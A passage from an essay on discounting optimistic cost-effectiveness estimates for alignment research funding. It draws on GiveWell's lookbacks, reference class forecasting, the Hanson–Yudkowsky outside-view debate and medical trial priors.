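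The formula gives another reason to adjust inputs separately. Suppose agendas C and D each have an estimated value of 100x, found by multiplying a well-measured number with a shrinkage weight of 0.9 by a rough guess with a weight of 0.1. For C, both numbers are 10x. For D, the well-measured number is 100x and the rough guess is 1x. If the errors are independent and the prior for each number is 1x, shrinking the numbers separately gives a median of 10x for C and 63x for D. Shrinking the total gives C and D the same result, because it uses only the 100x estimate. If both numbers vary equally under the prior, the weight on the total is 0.18 and that result is 2.3x.

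The total does have one advantage when a single optimistic person supplied every input. That person's errors are correlated, and a funder who looks at each input separately may miss their combined size. A record of how the person's past totals turned out would show it.

Adjusting inputs also requires noticing which ones need it, and GiveWell found two that it had missed. Its model for mosquito nets reduced their effect by 59% in Chad to account for insecticide resistance, but by only 14% in neighboring Nigeria. These figures were averages of tests in each country, and in many countries individual test results ranged from 0% to 100%. GiveWell decided that it was probably mistaking noise for differences between countries, and considered shrinking each country's figure toward the regional average as one remedy.

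The other was a figure for rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhea. GiveWell's model attributed 2% of young children's diarrhea deaths to the virus in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi. The Bihar figure made the rotavirus vaccine look almost useless against diarrhea deaths in India, where a randomized trial had found that it cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%. GiveWell concluded that dividing data by age, region and disease makes an evaluator especially likely to select on noise. An alignment funder runs the same risk when splitting one broad agenda into many narrow ones and funding the one with the best estimate.

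### Discounting only once

GiveWell's 0.13 factor for deworming already allows for a lucky trial result, so, as titotal points out, adding a correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake. Applying the factor twice would reduce the 10% income gain to 1.3% and then to 0.17%.

The 0.13 factor doesn't correct for every possible error in the estimate, though. GiveWell had assumed that the income gain stays constant for 40 years of working life, and in 2022 the Happier Lives Institute argued that it fades. GiveWell expected this criticism to lower its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%. That reduction is not double shrinkage, because it concerns how long the gain lasts, while the 0.13 concerns how large the gain was in the trial. To tell a separate correction from double shrinkage, a funder needs a list of the discounts an estimate already includes and the reason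 for each.

titotal also doubts that GiveWell has dealt with selection. It adjusts each program in isolation, so if one program is still much more uncertain than another after equal scrutiny, it appears to give the two best guesses equal credit. In principle that is correct. If each best guess really is the posterior mean, and the errors are independent, a program's expected value equals its best guess even when it ranks first.

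However, GiveWell's best guesses depend on its discounts. A program whose discount is too small is more likely to reach the top of the list, so GiveWell still tends to select programs it has overestimated. titotal's worry is justified to that extent. A funder can reduce the problem by setting the discounts before anyone calculates how they affect the ranking.

Christian Smith, who had been the point person for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, went further in his 2019 essay on Coverage Critic. He thought Bayesian corrections could work very well for an organization with many past estimates and precise measurements of how those projects turned out. Philanthropists rarely have such data, and he objected to their inventing priors instead. People who all think an event is unlikely may write down 10%, 1% or 0.001%, so the probability entered in a model can vary by a factor of ten thousand.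 Smith suggested comparing several models, consulting experts who think differently and testing models where the results are observable, but he offered no formula of his own.

GiveWell agreed that the optimizer's curse was a real threat but said it had looked for a way to adjust its models for it and found nothing promising. It pointed instead to its continued scrutiny of deworming, including independent reviews by its adviser David Roodman and discussions with skeptical researchers.

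Smith is right that an invented prior can make a guess seem more authoritative than it is, but donors who use no prior are in effect assuming a very wide one. The data he found missing would be a record of a funder's predictions and their outcomes.

### Forecasts and results

GiveWell began publishing such a record in July 2025. Its "lookbacks" typically compare the forecast for a grant with a new estimate made two or three years later. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* covers the grants to New Incentives and Helen Keller Intl in the table below, and *Looking Back to Give Better* (June 2026) adds the other three. "Cash" in the table means GiveWell's cash-transfer benchmark.

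| Grant | Forecast | Revised estimate | Main reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, payments for childhood vaccination in Nigeria ($17 million) | 4,300 deaths averted; 11 times cash | 7,900 deaths averted; about 25 times cash | Enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of $40 |
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A in Nigeria (first $5.5 million spent) | 2,200 deaths averted; 24 times cash | 450 deaths averted; 2 to 11 times cash, depending on the state | Less vitamin A deficiency, and more children getting supplements anyway |
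| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers for drinking water (about $65 million) | About half of people using them | About a sixth | Routine monitoring had overstated use |
| Against Malaria Foundation, nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | About 25% fewer child deaths | About 25% fewer | No large change |
| Results for Development, pneumonia treatment in Tanzania ($13 million) | Not stated as deaths averted | About as cost-effective as forecast | No large change |

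GiveWell also found that a 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which helps Indian mills add iron and vitamins to flour, was far more cost-effective than it had estimated. Production of fortified flour grew 30-fold, and the program spent much less than budgeted.

The large errors in the table came from inputs other than the trial effects that GiveWell carefully discounts. Its discount factor of 0.74 lowers vitamin A's effect on deaths by about a quarter. In the Helen Keller lookback, the estimate of deaths averted then fell by a further 80% because of the deficiency rate and the number of children already getting supplements. Cost explains most of the change for New Incentives, and use explains the shortfall for the dispensers.

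This pattern partly reflects what a lookback can measure. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Alex Cohen, who leads the team responsible for the first lookbacks, explained that the New Incentives review used enrollment and vaccination data but did not include a new trial of whether the program reduced deaths. The review could therefore have missed an error in GiveWell's estimate of the effect on deaths. In its review of nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, however, GiveWell could compare the survival of children born just before and just after a campaign, because campaigns reached provinces at different times. None of these reviews tests the 0.13 for deworming, and GiveWell says it does not know whether that discount is too large or too small.

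The dispensers show that an expert review of a model can miss a large error. The other first prize in the 2022 contest went to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present's detailed critique of GiveWell's water treatment analysis. GiveWell expected the critique to change its estimate for the dispensers by 5% to 10%. A separate study in Kenya measured much less chlorine use than Evidence Action's routine monitoring had, which led GiveWell to discover that the number of users was off by a factor of three. Julie Faller, a GiveWell program director, attributed most of the gap to field staff departing from the written procedure, for instance in choosing which households to visit. Three or four such biases multiplied together produced a large error. GiveWell decided not to renew the grant.

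The lookbacks can contain errors too. Twelve days after publishing the first two, GiveWell found a mistake in the one on New Incentives. After the correction, its estimate of the deaths that $120 million in grants had averted or would avert rose from about 27,000 to about 45,000.

By a rough calculation, the forecasts for the five grants in the table were typically off by a factor of about 2.5 (a root mean square error of 0.39 on a log10 scale). New Incentives averted 1.8 times as many deaths as forecast. Helen Keller Intl fell short of its forecast by a factor of 4.9, and the dispensers fell short by a factor of about 3 if their value is proportional to use. The forecasts for the other two were about right. GiveWell's own uncertainty ranges look about as wide. For a net campaign in Uganda, its best guess was 18 times cash, with a 50% chance of a value between 7 and 27, which corresponds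 to an SD of a factor of about 2.7 if the distribution is lognormal.

The same five grants averaged about a third below forecast on the log scale, but the results vary too much for five cases to establish a bias, and including Fortify Health would raise the average. GiveWell chose its first lookbacks partly because the grants were large and the findings could inform upcoming decisions, so they are not a random sample. The record also omits programs that GiveWell rejected, some of which it may have discounted too heavily.

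New Incentives could have been one of them. According to Cohen, its estimate was close to the funding threshold when GiveWell first considered it. The essay *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* sketched a formal Bayesian adjustment and concluded that a low prior for GiveWell's top charities could mean giving New Incentives less. Even a well-chosen discount will be too harsh on some programs, so one program that beat its forecast does not discredit the adjustment. To find out how often the discount is too harsh, a funder would have to fund some programs just below the threshold and track their results.

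A factor of 2.5 probably underestimates the error for alignment agendas, because GiveWell's programs have trials, cost records and beneficiaries whom staff can count, and these forecasts already included its discounts. The invented agenda B had an error SD of only a factor of 1.8. Raising that to 2.5 lowers its shrinkage weight from 0.8 to 0.62 and its posterior mean value from 7.2x to about 5.4x. That is still higher than agenda A's 4.3x, but by much less.

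### When two evaluators rate the same grants

Without waiting for results, a funder can check how much its estimates depend on who makes them by having another funder analyze the same grants. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and GiveWell each analyzed a sample of the other's grants in 2022. The same grants came out 1.18 times as cost-effective under Coefficient Giving's methods as under GiveWell's.

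They repeated the exercise in 2025 with new grants. On GiveWell's grants the ratio was 1.11, almost the same as before. GiveWell is more skeptical about evidence but counts more secondary benefits, and the two differences nearly cancel out. On Coefficient Giving's own grants the ratio was roughly 3, up from 1.27 in 2022. Those grants include much more policy work and research and development, for which staff have to guess how likely a project is to succeed and how long its effects will last. Coefficient Giving now uses a factor of 1.6, which gives equal weight to the two sets of researchers. It suspects the 2022 figure was too low.

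The ratio of 3 measures disagreement and does not show who is right. GiveWell may be too skeptical of this kind of work, and different researchers looked at different grants in the two years. But the disagreement is largest where the estimates depend on guesses about success and lasting effects, as an alignment agenda's estimate does. Coefficient Giving also suspects it is mildly biased in favor of its own grants, which is a reason not to rely only on an agenda's supporters for its estimate.

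The factor of 1.6 is a flat adjustment, so it can change how much money goes to each organization but not the ranking of grants within either portfolio. To decide between two agendas estimated by the same team, a funder still has to work out which parts of each estimate are weak.

### Discounting the steps of an agenda

GiveWell's reason for adjusting inputs applies even more strongly to alignment research. Few people can judge whether 100x is a believable value for an agenda, but many researchers have seen a method work on small models and then fail on larger ones. It is therefore better to discount the assumption that the method scales than to discount the total estimate.

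Suppose researchers estimate a 60% chance that their proposed method will scale. The funder lists earlier methods that worked on small models and finds that one in ten kept working on much larger ones. If she gives the researchers' figure a weight of 0.3, her estimate is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%, and the agenda's estimated value falls by a factor of 2.4. These numbers are invented, but showing the calculation lets someone who disagrees dispute the list of earlier methods or the weight, which is easier than disputing a general feeling that the agenda is overrated.

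She can treat the other steps the same way, as long as the prior for each step assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose she next estimates the chance that AI developers will adopt the method. If she uses the adoption rate for all proposed methods, including those that developers ignored for not scaling, she discounts for scaling twice.

The lookbacks are a reason to examine the mundane steps as closely as the scientific ones. Checking what the method would cost developers and how many teams would use it may be more useful than rereading the original experiment. The funder should also ask what would happen without her grant. In Tanzania, the government already wanted more clinics to stock amoxicillin, the pneumonia drug, when Results for Development began to help. The share of clinics with the drug rose from 48% to 90%, but stocks of several medicines outside the program also rose,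 though more slowly. GiveWell took the difference as some evidence that the program had helped. If a large AI developer would have produced the same method a year later anyway, the funder should credit her grant only with the value of having it a year earlier.

The total may still look wrong after all of this. If a model rates one program at 20 times cash and another at 10, but staff expected them to be equal, GiveWell advises finding and reconsidering the inputs responsible rather than simply cutting the 20 to 15. That is sensible when the fault lies in a listed step, but it won't reveal a step that nobody thought to list. For that, the funder needs to know how whole projects turned out compared with their plans.

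## Building projects and the choice of a reference class

Kahneman once made a bad forecast even though the record of comparable projects was available to him. In the 1970s he assembled a team of teachers, psychology students and a curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that they had met weekly for about a year and drafted a couple of chapters when he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

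He then asked Fox how similar teams had done. Fox realized that about 40% had never finished, and he could not think of one that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He rated this team slightly below average. Fox's own written estimate had been close to everyone else's, because he had never connected what he knew about other teams with his forecast for this one. The team discussed this for a few minutes and then carried on. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it.

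Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. He claims only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes that a detailed forecast is far off. Fox's 40% failure rate counted teams that never finished, so Kahneman's team succeeded by that measure. A research agenda's failure rate also depends on whether success means completing the work or changing what AI developers do.

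### Flyvbjerg's procedure for cost overruns

Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, turned the outside view into a routine called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its three steps, which work as follows for a British road with an estimated cost of £100 million.

1. The planners choose a class of completed projects, broad enough to give useful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable. For roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 projects.
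2. They obtain the distribution of cost overruns in that class. Of the road projects, 40% overran by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%.
3. They place the new road in that distribution and decide how much risk of an overrun to accept. For a 50% risk they add 15% to the budget, for a 20% risk 32%, and for a 10% risk 45%. The £100 million becomes £115 million, £132 million or £145 million.

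Planners may add less than the standard percentage to a cost estimate only if they have evidence that they estimate costs much better than the planners of earlier projects did. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied this rule to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. The standard additions for rail, 40% and 57%, gave £357 million and £400 million, and Arup saw little justification for a smaller addition.

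*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes the method as moving the promoters' best guess toward the class average and widening their range of uncertainty, which sounds like shrinkage. But the procedure for roads keeps the planners' £100 million and multiplies it by a correction for the usual error in such figures, rather than moving it toward the cost of an average road. Flyvbjerg's class pairs forecasts with outcomes, while Fox's contained only outcomes.

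A funder with a record like Flyvbjerg's, which includes both forecasts and outcomes, can keep an estimate based on an agenda's details and correct it for the usual optimism. This correction would apply the same discount to every agenda in the class, so it would not change their ranking. A record of outcomes alone gives her a prior, but she must find the standard deviation of the estimates' errors elsewhere.

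### Did the forecasts improve?

The British government made the method mandatory for large projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compares 39 transport projects approved afterwards with the 50 large public projects in an earlier Treasury review. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%.

This comparison probably overstates the improvement. Of Park's 39 projects, 35 were roads, for which Flyvbjerg had found an average overrun of only 20.4%. Adding 15% to the budget of a road that would otherwise overrun by 20.4% cuts the overrun to 4.7%, which is also Park's average for the later roads. The samples differ, so the exact match may be a coincidence, but the larger budgets alone could explain the whole improvement.

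The method is meant to produce more realistic budgets, but more realistic budgets do not mean that planners became better at predicting which projects would go wrong. A reference class can correct the average error in a set of estimates while leaving each estimate very uncertain. The overruns on Park's British projects had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and the projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

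Park also looked at 68 American projects that did not use the method. Their budgets were supposed to give a 70% chance of avoiding an overrun, but only 53% of the projects avoided one. The British budgets were supposed to give a 50% chance, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. With only 39 projects in the British sample, the difference could be luck. Both samples omit canceled projects, which Park says include many of the worst. A funder who judged alignment methods only by those that reached publication would make the same omission.

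Other evidence is mixed but mostly favorable. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that the method forecast both cost and time better than common alternatives on data from real projects. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* argues that the method was inaccurate for the Signalling Programme, but that is a single project.

Incentives are a more serious problem. Flyvbjerg attributes overruns partly to honest optimism and partly to cities that deliberately understate costs to win funding. He expected little demand for accurate forecasts from such cities unless somebody penalized inaccurate ones. Kahneman told Park that the method could also counter deliberate distortion if independent agencies did the checking. Park also notes that planners who expect a correction may make their forecasts even more optimistic. Likewise, a funder who announces that she divides every claimed value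 by ten should expect the claims to rise.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on unprecedented cases

Other roads are an obvious reference class for a new road, but advanced AI has no such obvious class. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed comparing it with past abrupt shifts between economic eras, each with much faster growth than the last. He thought human-level machine intelligence could bring another such shift.

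By Hanson's figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years. The modern economy doubles about every 15 years, and Hanson extrapolated that it would double every week or two in the next era. His reference class contains only three earlier accelerations, by factors of about 150, 270 and 60. Dividing 15 years by each of these gives doubling times of 3 to 14 weeks, so the forecast depends on the method of extrapolation as well as the reference class.

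Hanson also used other reference classes. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he saw the current AI boom as similar to earlier ones and thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. One comparison is about how fast growth would become, and the other is about when AI would arrive. But if a funder heard only one of them, their view of how urgent alignment research is would depend heavily on which one they heard.

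In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky objected to ending an argument with such a comparison. He accepted the outside view for homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar tasks in the past. Yudkowsky compared such cases to balls drawn from the same barrel, because the next case resembles the past ones as closely as they resemble each other, and similar causes produce them all. He did not think farming, industry and self-improving AI were alike in this way.

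Yudkowsky argued that when a new case is not clearly the same kind of thing as the past cases, people play "reference class tennis", each choosing a different class. One LessWrong user had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion because it belonged with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson's class implied faster growth across the whole economy. Yudkowsky could have grouped AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and predicted a complete break with the past. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterward that it followed from the right class. He suspected that people in such disputes search for a class that supports what they already believe.

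Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to end the discussion. He saw inside and outside views as a continuum. Outside views use surface features that are known to be informative, while inside views use more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky relied on the concepts of "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson wanted to see how well other people had predicted things with them. Yudkowsky preferred to list the underlying events without labels and ask how much could be learned about AI from them. He thought very little could be learned from the rise of agriculture when it was described this way.

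Yudkowsky is right that a poor reference class cannot settle a question, but its weakness does not make a detailed argument more reliable. Doubt about the class widens the prior, which raises the shrinkage weight on the detailed estimate, but doubt about a long chain of inference lowers that weight. A researcher who defends a high estimate by showing that her agenda has no close precedent therefore also needs to show that her own reasoning is accurate to within a known margin.

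### What people mean by "outside view"

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained in *Taboo “Outside View”* that the term had come to cover very different methods. He had heard people apply it to extrapolating trends, deferring to expert surveys, averaging several methods, correcting for bias by an intuitive amount and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction. He listed one well-known model of AI timelines among the things people called outside views and also among those they called inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He thought the other uses gained credibility from research on reference classes, even though that research had not tested them. He recommended that people drop both terms and name the method they were using.

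One reviewer of the post thought this went too far, since people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy" without making them useless. The reviewer's milder advice was to ask what someone means by the term, which Kokotajlo called very sensible, though he stood by his own advice. Another reader found the terms helpful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. A funder can easily follow the milder advice when a colleague says that an agenda looks weak "on the outside view", by asking which cases he has in mind, how many there are and how they turned out.

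Some of that credibility comes from forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers give probabilities for geopolitical events. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues tested a training module of less than an hour that taught forecasters several techniques, including looking for comparison classes. Over four years, trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones. Because the module taught these techniques together, the result does not show how much of the gain came from comparison classes.

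Kokotajlo adds that the tournaments do not support a popular method of making one estimate from the outside view and another from the inside view, then averaging them with weights chosen by intuition. His criticism also applies to shrinkage unless the funder has evidence for the variances that set its weight.

### The reference class problem

A research agenda belongs to several reference classes, each with its own success rate, so naming one class does not show that it is the right one. Suppose a small nonprofit proposes to detect deception by examining an AI model's internal activity. Its agenda is a machine-learning project, an alignment project, a nonprofit project and perhaps its leader's first large project.

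Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many thought it was a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions. His answer was that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. The agenda has one probability of success given that it is a machine-learning project and another given that it is a nonprofit's project, and the two do not contradict each other. Hájek conceded that this does not settle which probability a person should act on.

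Each condition added to a reference class makes the remaining cases more similar but fewer. The narrowest class that fits an agenda contains only the agenda itself, whose outcome nobody knows yet. Flyvbjerg could combine a broad range of road projects because statistical tests showed similar risks of overrun. A funder of alignment research has too few scored cases to run such tests.

### Five classes for an alignment agenda

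| Class | What counts as success | Available data | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematical conjectures | A proof or disproof that experts accept | Lists of well-known problems and the dates of their solutions | An agenda's problem may be badly posed, and solving it may change nothing in practice |
| Young scientific fields | Methods or predictions that people outside the field rely on | Histories, mostly of fields that survived | A field can mature over a century, but an agenda has to deliver before the AI systems it concerns |
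| Large engineering efforts | A working result close to budget and schedule | Hundreds of projects with both forecasts and outcomes | Engineers usually know that the thing can be built |
| Drug development | Approval by a regulator | Large databases of drug candidates and trials | Alignment has no agreed trial for the harms it aims to prevent |
| Earlier alignment agendas | AI developers use the method and it makes their systems safer | Few cases, and fewer with agreed outcomes | Many earlier agendas concerned kinds of AI that nobody had built |

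The two classes at the top of the table probably have opposite biases. Conjectures become famous partly because attempts to prove them fail, so lists of famous conjectures leave out those settled quickly and make mathematics look less successful than it is. Historians write more about genetics than about fields that faded away, which makes young fields look more successful than they are. To correct either bias, a funder would need a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as all the problems posed at a conference or all the new programs a science agency funded in one year.

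Engineering has better records, but they mostly cover projects that worked and missed their forecasts by modest amounts. Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average and carried 51% fewer passengers. If benefits are proportional to passengers, a project with both average errors delivers only about a third of the forecast benefit per pound (0.49 divided by 1.45). A subway that opens late with half the expected passengers is still useful, whereas an alignment method that fails on the systems it was meant for may be worth nothing. Dividing the estimated value by three is therefore probably too small a discount for an agenda whose basic idea is untested. It is more reasonable for an agenda that applies a proven technique to larger models, where the main doubts concern cost and use.

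Drug development is a better reference class than building projects for an agenda that may fail completely, because many drug candidates look promising in early tests and then don't work in patients. Earlier alignment agendas are closest in subject and share some obstacles, such as getting AI developers to adopt a method that slows them down. But the people who know those agendas best often took part in them or in rival ones, so two judges may disagree about whether the same agenda succeeded.

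The funder can also use different reference classes for different steps of an agenda. She might compare a theoretical step with conjectures, a large experiment with engineering projects, and adoption with the uptake of earlier safety methods. If she then multiplies the chances of all the steps, she should not combine the result with a success rate for whole agendas as if the two were independent, because both include the risk that the theory fails.

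### Using several classes at once

When no single class clearly fits, a funder can give each one a weight equal to her probability that it is the right comparison. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the success rates are 5% for agendas that resemble open conjectures, 20% for those that resemble young fields and 40% for those that resemble engineering efforts. She gives these classes weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The combined success rate is

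0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 16.5%

Someone who thinks the agenda is mostly engineering might reverse the weights on conjectures and engineering and get 27%. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.6, much less than the factor of eight between the lowest and highest success rates. The two people can also look for evidence that would settle the weights.

An early result can provide such evidence. Suppose the agenda solves its first subproblem within a year, which happens for 10% of conjecture-like agendas, 30% of field-like ones and 60% of engineering-like ones. Multiplying each weight by the matching percentage and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives about 0.19, 0.35 and 0.46. The combined success rate rises to 26%. This assumes that the early result is evidence only about which class the agenda belongs to. If it is also evidence that the agenda will succeed within its class,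 the rate should rise further.

The same approach works for agenda value. Agenda A had an estimate of 100x, with an error SD of 1 in log10 units and a prior with a mean of 0 and an SD of 0.5. If the funder instead thinks A is equally likely to belong to a class centered at −0.5 or one centered at 0.5, each with an SD of 0.5, the prior mean is still 0. But the prior variance doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, because the difference between the classes adds to the variation within them. This raises A's posterior median from 2.5x to about 5x.

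Part of that rise occurs because a 100x estimate is more likely to come from the better class, so seeing one raises that class's probability from 50% to 83%. The funder should therefore set her weights before she sees the estimate, or she may count it twice.

Mixing treats the classes as alternatives. If a small class lies inside a larger one, she can instead shrink the small class's success rate toward the larger class's rate, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two of four earlier agendas using a similar method succeeded, compared with 10% of agendas in a broader class. The 50% rate is more relevant but rests on only four cases. BeerAdvocate added ten average reviews to each beer's score, and the funder can likewise add ten imaginary agendas with the broader success rate:

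(2 + 10 × 10%) / (4 + 10) = 21%

If 20 of 40 similar agendas had succeeded, the same calculation would give 42%, because the broader class gets less weight when the record of similar agendas is larger.

The right number of imaginary agendas depends on how much success rates vary among the small classes within the broader one. If those rates follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, the number is p(1 − p)/V − 1, where p is the broader class's success rate and V is the variance of the small classes' true rates. With p at 10%, ten imaginary agendas correspond to an SD of about 9 percentage points between small classes. An SD of 15 points would reduce the number to three and raise the estimate for the agenda from 21% to 33%.

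To estimate V, the funder needs outcomes from several small classes. If she has only one or two, she can borrow V from a field with better records or report her answer for a range of values.

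## Medical research, where the prior can be measured

Medicine has tens of thousands of completed cases with recorded outcomes, so researchers can estimate a prior from data. They have measured how large treatment effects are compared with the errors in trials, how often a promising laboratory finding becomes a treatment, and how often a drug that enters human testing reaches the market.

### True effects in the Cochrane trials

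*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) uses one result, the main one where possible, from each of 23,747 randomized trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, the leading collection of reviews of medical evidence. Each result is an estimated treatment effect and its standard error. The estimate divided by the standard error is the trial's z-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its z-value is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

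Nobody observes a trial's true effect, but the distribution of true effects can be worked out from the z-values. A z-value is the trial's signal-to-noise ratio (the true effect divided by the standard error) plus random noise with a variance of 1. The variance of the z-values is therefore the variance of the signal-to-noise ratios plus 1. Van Zwet and colleagues fitted the z-values with a mixture of four normal distributions, all centered on zero, and subtracted 1 from the variance of each. The last column below shows the result of applying the shrinkage formula to each group, with an error variance of 1.

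| Share of trials | SD of z-values | SD of signal-to-noise ratios | Shrinkage weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 31% | 1.71 | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 2.40 | 2.18 | 0.83 |
| 7% | 5.65 | 5.56 | 0.97 |

The median absolute signal-to-noise ratio is 0.84, which gives a trial only a 13% chance of a significant result. Most trials are designed to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting an effect that would matter to patients. *How large should the next study be?* explains that an 80% chance requires a ratio of 2.8, so the median ratio is about 30% of what such a trial is designed to detect. Van Zwet and colleagues think this is mainly because many treatments don't provide the hoped-for benefit, although recruitment problems and more variation among patients than expected may also contribute.

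To shrink a new result, an analyst uses its z-value to work out how likely the trial is to belong to each of the four groups, then uses those probabilities to average the groups' weights. For a barely significant result (z = 1.96), the probabilities are about 26%, 36%, 34% and 4%, and the average weight is 0.63. For a strong result (z = 5), the first group is almost ruled out, the last has a probability of 33%, and the average weight is 0.86. Suppose a drug appears to lower blood pressure by 10 points. The shrunken estimate is 6.3 points if the standard error is 5.1, and 8.6 points if it is 2. Van Zwet and colleagues also report that barely significant results overestimate the effect by a median factor of 1.7.

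Stronger results keep a larger share of their size because the prior has a heavy tail. A single normal prior with the same variance would shrink every result to 81% of its size, which is too high for barely significant results and too low for very strong ones. This supports Toby Ord's objection to Karnofsky that a prior with thin tails makes great successes too unlikely. It doesn't settle their other disagreement, about how fast errors grow with the size of a claim, because trials have measured standard errors, unlike rough guesses about charities.

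The Cochrane prior never multiplies an estimate by less than about 0.53, even when the result is close to zero. GiveWell's factor of 0.74 for vitamin A is within the range this prior can produce, but its factor of 0.13 for deworming is far below it. The general record of medical trials would not justify such a large discount, so it has to rest on GiveWell's specific reasons for doubting the deworming result.

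### A narrower class and missing trials

Even with this much data, the discount depends on the reference class. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) fits a similar mixture to 178 placebo-controlled trials from the Cochrane database, all in Phase III, the last stage of testing before approval. The table shows how much of a result remains after shrinking it toward each prior.

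| z-value | All Cochrane trials | Phase III placebo trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 63% | 87% |
| 3 | 73% | 88% |
| 5 | 86% | 90% |

A barely significant result shrinks by 37% under the broad prior but only 13% under the narrow one. One likely reason is that Phase III treatments have already passed earlier tests. An analyst who knows a trial is in Phase III should normally use the narrower class, since its 178 trials are enough for a useful estimate.

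If disappointing trials were missing from the database, both priors would be too wide and would shrink estimates too little. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reanalyzes 23,551 of the Cochrane results with a method designed to withstand selective reporting. The method uses only 6,119 of them, so its uncertainty ranges are typically much wider. The findings are consistent with earlier evidence of some, but limited, publication bias. Alignment researchers don't have to register their experiments in advance, so a funder who collected published alignment results would have more reason to worry about missing failures.

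van Zwet and colleagues expected some statisticians to reject the idea that a new trial is comparable with tens of thousands of others. They suggested using the database for calibration. An analyst with additional reasons for optimism can treat the chance of success it implies as a lower bound, and one with additional reasons for pessimism can treat it as an upper bound.

### Promising claims from the laboratory

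The Cochrane prior applies to treatments already tested in people. An alignment agenda is often at an earlier stage, with an interesting result and an argument that it will matter. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) measured how often such arguments proved correct in medicine. The study identified 101 articles, published between 1979 and 1983 in six major basic-science journals, in which researchers clearly claimed that their work promised a new treatment or a new way to prevent disease, and checked what had happened to each technology by October 2002.

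| Outcome by October 2002 | Number | Share of the 101 claims |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomized trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one published trial with a favorable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% |
| Used extensively for the licensed purpose | 1 | 1% |

This is the closest measured comparison to a vivid claim about a research agenda. The researchers chose the articles for what their authors promised, and the list included claims that were never fulfilled. With 101 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 5% licensing rate is about 2% to 11%.

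A funder who wants to raise a similar claim's odds of success from 5 to 96 to even needs evidence that is about 19 times as likely for a future success as for a future failure. Enthusiasm cannot be that evidence, because all 101 articles expressed it. A favorable early trial would help, but 14 of the 19 technologies that had one were not licensed.

Like Seymour Fox's memory of other curriculum teams, the study records outcomes but not forecasts, so it supplies a prior but no error SD. It also cannot separate bad ideas from neglected ones, because 74 of the 101 technologies never reached a published randomized trial and some of those might have worked. When an author had an industry affiliation, clinical testing came about eight times as fast, with a confidence interval of 3 to 19. Companies may have supplied money and expertise, or they may have joined the projects that already looked best.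 Funders face the same ambiguity when an AI developer's staff co-wrote an agenda.

The 5% includes successes that may have taken two decades, although technologies with no published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely to get one later. A funder who expects dangerous AI systems within ten years needs the rate for successes within ten years, which cannot be higher than 5%.

### From the first human trial to approval

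Records of drug development begin later, when a company first tests a drug in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests whether the drug works against a given disease, and Phase III tests it in larger groups and against alternatives. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) reports success rates for 2014 to 2023 from 10,954 programs, each for one drug and one disease. Chancellor's employer, Citeline, sells the underlying data. The last column is the product of his rates for the remaining stages.

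| Stage the program has reached | Chance of passing this stage | Chance of eventual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 14% |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 50% |
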